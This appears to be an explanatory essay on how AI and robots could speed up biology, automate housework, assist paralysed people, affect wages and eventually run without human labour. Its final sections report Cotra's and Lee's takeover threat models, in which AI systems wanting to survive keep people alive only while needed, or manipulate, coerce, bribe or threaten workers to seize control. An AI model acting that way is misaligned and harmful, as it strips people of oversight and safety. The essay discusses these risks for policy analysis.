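Amodei predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His argument depends on a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks account for more than half of progress in biology. One was CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry it, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. If they lacked the idea rather than the equipment, AI could plausibly make such discoveries ten times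 as often.

The rest of biology might not speed up as much, though. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the rest continues at today's pace. Total progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, so 50 to 100 years of progress at today's rate would take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei expects most other advances to follow from the major discoveries, which would make them come faster too, but this is his judgment as a former biologist who now runs an AI company.

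### What laboratory robots would speed up

Robots can work much more easily in laboratories than in homes. Scientists can put samples in standard plates at fixed positions, just as warehouse operators design aisles around machines. A laboratory robot doesn't need a humanlike hand to move liquid between wells, and the AI that directs it can read the results directly from the instruments.

Suppose a team is improving a protein over ten rounds, each depending on the results of the last. A round takes ten days of design and analysis, five eight-hour days of handling samples, and five days of waiting for cells to grow. Robots that handle samples at a person's speed but work around the clock would finish those 40 hours of handling in 1.7 days.

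| Who does the work | Days per round | Days for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 20 | 200 |
| AI does the thinking, people handle samples | 10 | 100 |
| AI does the thinking, robots handle samples | 6.7 | 67 |
| As above, but handling takes no time | 5 | 50 |

In this example, AI halves the time without any robots, and the robots then save another third. Faster robots couldn't get the project below 50 days because the cells would still need five days per round. Adding more robots might help more. If they tested enough extra designs in each round for the team to finish in five rounds instead of ten, the project would take about 33 days.

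OpenAI's protein work suggests why testing many designs at once could be valuable. Across the experiments that Infobae describes, the laboratory work covered more than 1,000 proteins, most of which could in principle be grown at the same time. But an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it. For this reason, Amodei doubts that even very powerful AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, although he thinks 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years might be possible.

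### Delays that would remain

Robots would help most with delays caused by a shortage of manual labor, and least with those caused by biology or law. The first four rows use Amodei's descriptions of how long experiments take.

| Delay | Typical length | What robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells or waiting for a reaction | Days, sometimes weeks | Run more experiments at once |
| Animal experiments | Months or more | Look after more animals at once |
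| Studies of patients | Often years | Prepare and test samples faster |
| Studies of long-term effects | Up to decades | Almost nothing |
| Permits | Depends on the government | Almost nothing, beyond producing safety data sooner |

Better drugs could shorten clinical trials more than robots could. Amodei writes that much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work, such as a cancer treatment that adds a few months of life. Researchers need large trials to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the benefit:

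patients needed = constant ÷ benefit²

A trial of a drug with three times the benefit would therefore need about one-ninth as many patients. This is another way thinking can replace physical work, since a smaller trial needs fewer nurses, scans and appointments. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

Follow-up takes longer when the benefit is slow to appear. To find out whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives, researchers would have to wait decades or find a measurement that reliably predicts how fast someone is aging. Amodei considers such a measurement perhaps the most important missing tool for research on aging. Taking it wouldn't require a robot, since nurses can already draw the blood.

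Outside medicine, physical work often causes more of the delay, so robots could save more time. If a power station takes three years to permit and two years to build, robots that build five times as fast would cut the total from five years to 3.4. Eliminating the permit wait without any robots would cut the total to two years.

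## What capable robots would change in people's lives

Whether robots would expand human potential is easier to judge by looking at what particular people could do that they can't do now. A parent might have an extra free hour in the evening, and a man who can't move his hands might have a drink without waiting for a caregiver. Robots could also work in places where people would die. But they would compete with people for jobs, and this could leave people with less power, since their power comes partly from others needing their work.

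### Half of the housework

Every year the US government asks thousands of people to describe everything they did on one day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives the results for 2025. These averages are in minutes a day and cover everyone aged 15 and over, including people who did no chores that day.

| Activity | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
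| Cleaning indoors | 12 | 27 | 20 |
| Laundry | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Putting things away | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Washing dishes and cleaning the kitchen | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Preparing food and drink | 25 | 41 | 34 |
| All housework and kitchen work, including small jobs not listed | 49 | 103 | 76 |
| Caring for people in the household | 22 | 37 | 29 |

A robot that did half of the housework and kitchen work would save the average person 38 minutes a day, or about 230 hours a year. Women would save 52 minutes a day and men 24.

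A robot could save people time without cooking, the chore that Rivière and Denain put in their lowest grade. Cleaning, laundry, putting things away and washing up make up 54% of total chore time. If a robot took over all of these, women would gain 62 minutes a day and men 23, and the gap in their chore time would shrink from about 55 minutes to 16. However, a robot that finished only 56% of its chores, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, would save the average person about 24 minutes a day. Its owner would lose some of that time finding the failures and finishing the work.

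The AI experts surveyed for *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) expected 39% of domestic work to be automatable within ten years. For the chores in the table, that would be about 30 minutes a day. The Japanese men on the panel were notably pessimistic, which the paper connects with the unequal division of housework in Japan.

Earlier household appliances saved less time than one might expect. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of working age spent about six hours a week less on home production in 1965 than in 1900, although most homes got electricity, running water, a refrigerator and a washing machine in those decades. A robot that did half of women's housework today would also save them six hours a week. The comparison is rough, because Ramey's measure includes childcare and shopping. Women's hours fell by another 12 a week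 by 2005, when many more of them had paid jobs. Men's hours rose by 13 a week between 1900 and 2005.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances saved so little time partly because standards rose. Families with a washing machine washed their clothes more often and stopped sending them to a laundress. Robot owners might also raise their standards, but an extra load of laundry would take none of their time if the robot loaded the machine, hung up the clothes and folded them.

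### Doing things without a caregiver

Even a slow robot that needs human control can be valuable to someone who can't use their hands. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 39-year-old man, paralyzed for 19 years, who was lent a wheeled robot with one arm. He wore a fabric sleeve on each forearm with 128 electrodes that picked up faint signals in muscles he could no longer move. When he tried to bend or turn a wrist, software recognized the signal and moved the robot.

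Over 12 days in his own home, he did 11 tasks with the robot, including drinking from a cup, wiping his face, scratching his shoulder, fetching an energy drink from another room and photographing his aquarium. In the final week, each task took between two and 13 minutes, and his time for getting a drink fell by about 33 seconds a day as he practiced. He could also ask the robot to line itself up with an object. This made his times more consistent, but it sometimes went wrong. The robot once mistook a two-colored cup for its lid, which helped make that attempt 75 seconds slower.

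Because the man who needed help controlled the robot himself, this is weak evidence that robots can do chores alone, but better evidence about whether they can help people live more independently. A robot that takes ten minutes to deliver a drink would be too slow for a factory, but someone who would otherwise wait an hour for a caregiver might be very glad of it. A researcher still stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary, and typically had to retrain the software twice a day.

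*Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc et al., 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, which a man with severe paralysis steered with a joystick in his mouth. In a 2024 competition for assistive technology, he completed nine of ten everyday tasks within a strict time limit. At home, he used the robot to heat a meal in a microwave, and to pour a glass of water and put a straw in it. He could name an object aloud, let the robot walk to it, and then take control to grasp it. The arm can carry 6 kilograms, compared with 1.5 for a commercial arm that attaches to a wheelchair, and the robot could eventually climb stairs. He had helped the team refine the controls for months, so a new user would probably do worse at first.

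Neither robot could lift a person out of bed or help someone wash, so people who need that care would still need caregivers, though perhaps for fewer hours.

### Companionship and physical care

Much of the research on "care robots" covers machines that give no physical help, such as PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch, and small humanoids that talk or play games with patients. A 2025 review in the journal *Geriatric Nursing* covered 41 studies of robots for emotional support, physical assistance and health management. It found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety, according to Market Business News.

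*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) used stricter criteria and had less encouraging results. It included only randomized trials and found 34, all of social robots, with a total of 2,476 participants. Patients' depression and quality of life improved slightly on average, but chance could explain the improvements. The only statistically significant benefit was for neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include the agitation and anxiety common in dementia. These improved by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical patient with a robot would do better than about 67% of those without one. But this result came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it statistically insignificant. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't support routine use.

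There is much less research on physical help. Che, Ruan and colleagues searched for studies published in English between January 2000 and April 2025 on robots that support frail older people, and found only nine.

Japanese nursing homes provide some of the best evidence on physical help, because many of them use machines that lift residents, help them walk or detect when they leave their beds. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that staff in homes with robots spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch, and that these homes restrained residents less. Pressure ulcers, which people get from lying too long in one position, fell by 26%, according to the think tank ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024). Falls at night also decreased by 7%. However, Lee and colleagues found more falls in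 homes that used robots to help residents move. A frail person who walks more has more chances to fall, so greater independence can bring more injuries even when the robot works as intended.

### Underwater, in mines and on Mars

Robots already do useful work in places that are dangerous for people. Remotely operated vehicles inspect pipelines and turn valves thousands of meters underwater, while commercial divers rarely go below about 300 meters. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, and its staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. Rovers have driven, drilled into rock and collected samples on Mars for years.

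Each of these machines does one kind of job, and people look after most of them. A driverless truck can carry ore all day, but a mechanic has to change its tires. More general robots could do the repairs, so a mining company could eventually keep everyone out of the pit. Radio signals barely travel underwater, so pilots usually control remotely operated vehicles through a cable from a ship. A robot that could replace a corroded part by itself wouldn't need the cable or the ship.

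The advantage would be greatest on Mars, where a signal takes about three to 22 minutes to arrive. If an operator on Earth needed ten corrections to pick up a loose bolt, and each took 20 minutes for the image to arrive and the command to return, the job would take more than three hours. NASA's InSight lander carried a probe to Mars that was supposed to hammer itself several meters into the ground, but the soil didn't grip it as expected. Engineers spent almost two years trying to help by pushing on it with the lander's arm, then gave up in January 2021 with the probe barely below the surface. An astronaut with a shovel, or a robot with an astronaut's skills, could probably have buried it in an afternoon.

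### Why people might become richer

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Shulman describes a world in which AI quickly works out how to control robots. Companies then rush to build billions of them, because each can do any physical work the economy needs. Houses, meals and care would become much cheaper, since much of their cost is labor.

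Mines, energy and permits would limit how fast this could happen, but even a small share of such an economy could support people well. If output per person rose tenfold and governments divided a tenth of total output equally among everyone, each person would receive as much as the economy produces per person today, without working.

### Why wages might fall

That outcome depends on somebody sharing the output. Most people live on wages, and robots would cap wages for any job they could do. If a robot can do an hour's worth of human work for $5, an employer won't keep paying a person $20 for it.

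Cheaper goods would make up for only part of the lost wages. Suppose a worker's wage falls by 75%, from $20 to $5, and robots cut the price of the goods that make up half her spending by the same 75%. The other half, such as rent on scarce city land, costs as much as before. Her old purchases cost 62.5% of what they did, but she earns 25% as much, so she can afford 40% of them (0.25 ÷ 0.625). Someone who owned shares in the robot company could become much richer at the same time.

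Some human jobs might survive even if AI and robots outperformed people at all mental and physical work. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI) argues against the idea that people's share of income would then fall to zero. For example, people might still want a human priest or football player. But if millions of former builders and drivers competed for such jobs, most of them would probably earn little.

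### What earlier robots did to jobs

The best-known study of industrial robots, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), found that they hurt local workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States has about 160 million workers, so a million robots, one full year of production from Tesla's line, would be about six per thousand. If humanoids had the same effect as those industrial arms, that many would lower American wages by about 2.6%.

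Studies of other countries found smaller losses or none. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues calculated that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for them. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots across 17 countries raised productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points a year without clearly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

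Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots also employed more staff. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes a study of about 860 homes, based on a 2017 survey. Because a growing home might buy robots and hire staff at the same time, a simple comparison could overstate the effect of robots on employment. The study therefore used differences in local subsidies, which led some homes to adopt robots for reasons unrelated to their growth. Those homes had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and less trouble keeping staff. All of the extra jobs were on flexible, often part-time contracts. Some of the workers may also have come from nearby homes, in which case employment across the sector rose by less.

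We can't learn much from any of these studies about general-purpose robots. A welder who lost his job to a robot arm could still drive a truck or stock shelves, which the arm couldn't do, but a general-purpose robot could do those jobs too. The nursing-home machines lifted people or monitored their beds, but none could do a caregiver's whole job, and the homes were already short of workers. Robots that fill vacancies in an aging country may hurt nobody, while the same robots could push down wages somewhere with plenty of workers. Too few humanoids do paid work so far to measure their effect on wages. Simulations such as Kording and Marinescu's depend on assumptions about how easily workers can move to other jobs.

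### If AI no longer needed people

Today's AI can't keep running without human labor. People run the power stations, replace broken computers and make the chips. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed watching for a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, with their robots and factories, could keep making more copies of themselves if every person suddenly died. They would have to repair the power supply and the data centers to keep running, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips to grow. Cotra thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

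The milestone matters to her because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. Until then, AI systems that want to survive have a reason to keep at least some people alive.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to full automation into three milestones, which she applies to each industry separately.

| Milestone | What would happen if the people left |
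|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines would still produce something, though perhaps very little |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the AI had left |
| Supremacy | Output would rise, because people only get in the way |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, the first milestone, because every combine harvester would stop without people. Chess is already past supremacy, the last one, since a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She argues that the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, so automating mines and chip plants would mainly require building enough robots. By the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated army, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

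Automated armies would be dangerous even if they obeyed every order, because rulers would no longer depend on soldiers, who can refuse orders. When hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed within days, partly because military units would not storm the parliament building.

Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes and labor, so a general strike can force a government to negotiate. If robots did most of the work, the government could tax the robots' owners instead, and a strike would achieve little. Citizens might still be able to vote, but they would have fewer ways to resist a government that ignored the result.

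### The last one percent

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the strongest case against Cotra's timeline when they debated it in Asterisk. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years and puts his median at 50 years. In his view, companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheap specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. The remaining work is scattered across places such as a mine in Chile, the top of a telephone pole or a crawl space under a house. He guesses that AI would still need tens of millions of people, which is consistent with 1% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, or 36 million.

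He also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on exactly those skills, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error, as a new employee does. Her answer is more convincing for chip plants, where an hour of lost production is very expensive, than for the thousands of minor suppliers that nobody is in a hurry to automate.

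Even if Timothy Lee is right about the timing, Cotra points out that AI could take control while it still depended on human workers, by manipulating or coercing them. Timothy Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it. If AI needed tens of millions of workers in many countries, it would be hard to coerce them in secret, and some of them could shut off the power. If it needed only a few hundred, it could bribe or threaten them all. Cotra would therefore like someone to track how many people the AI industry still needs and how fast that number falls.

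Governments could also slow that fall on purpose, such as by requiring human crews at power stations and human approval before a weapon fires. Cotra doubts that regulation would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry sells little to ordinary consumers and few rules apply to it. That reasoning applies less to nuclear plants, mines and armies, which governments already control closely. Governments might still drop such rules if a rival's automated army looked stronger.
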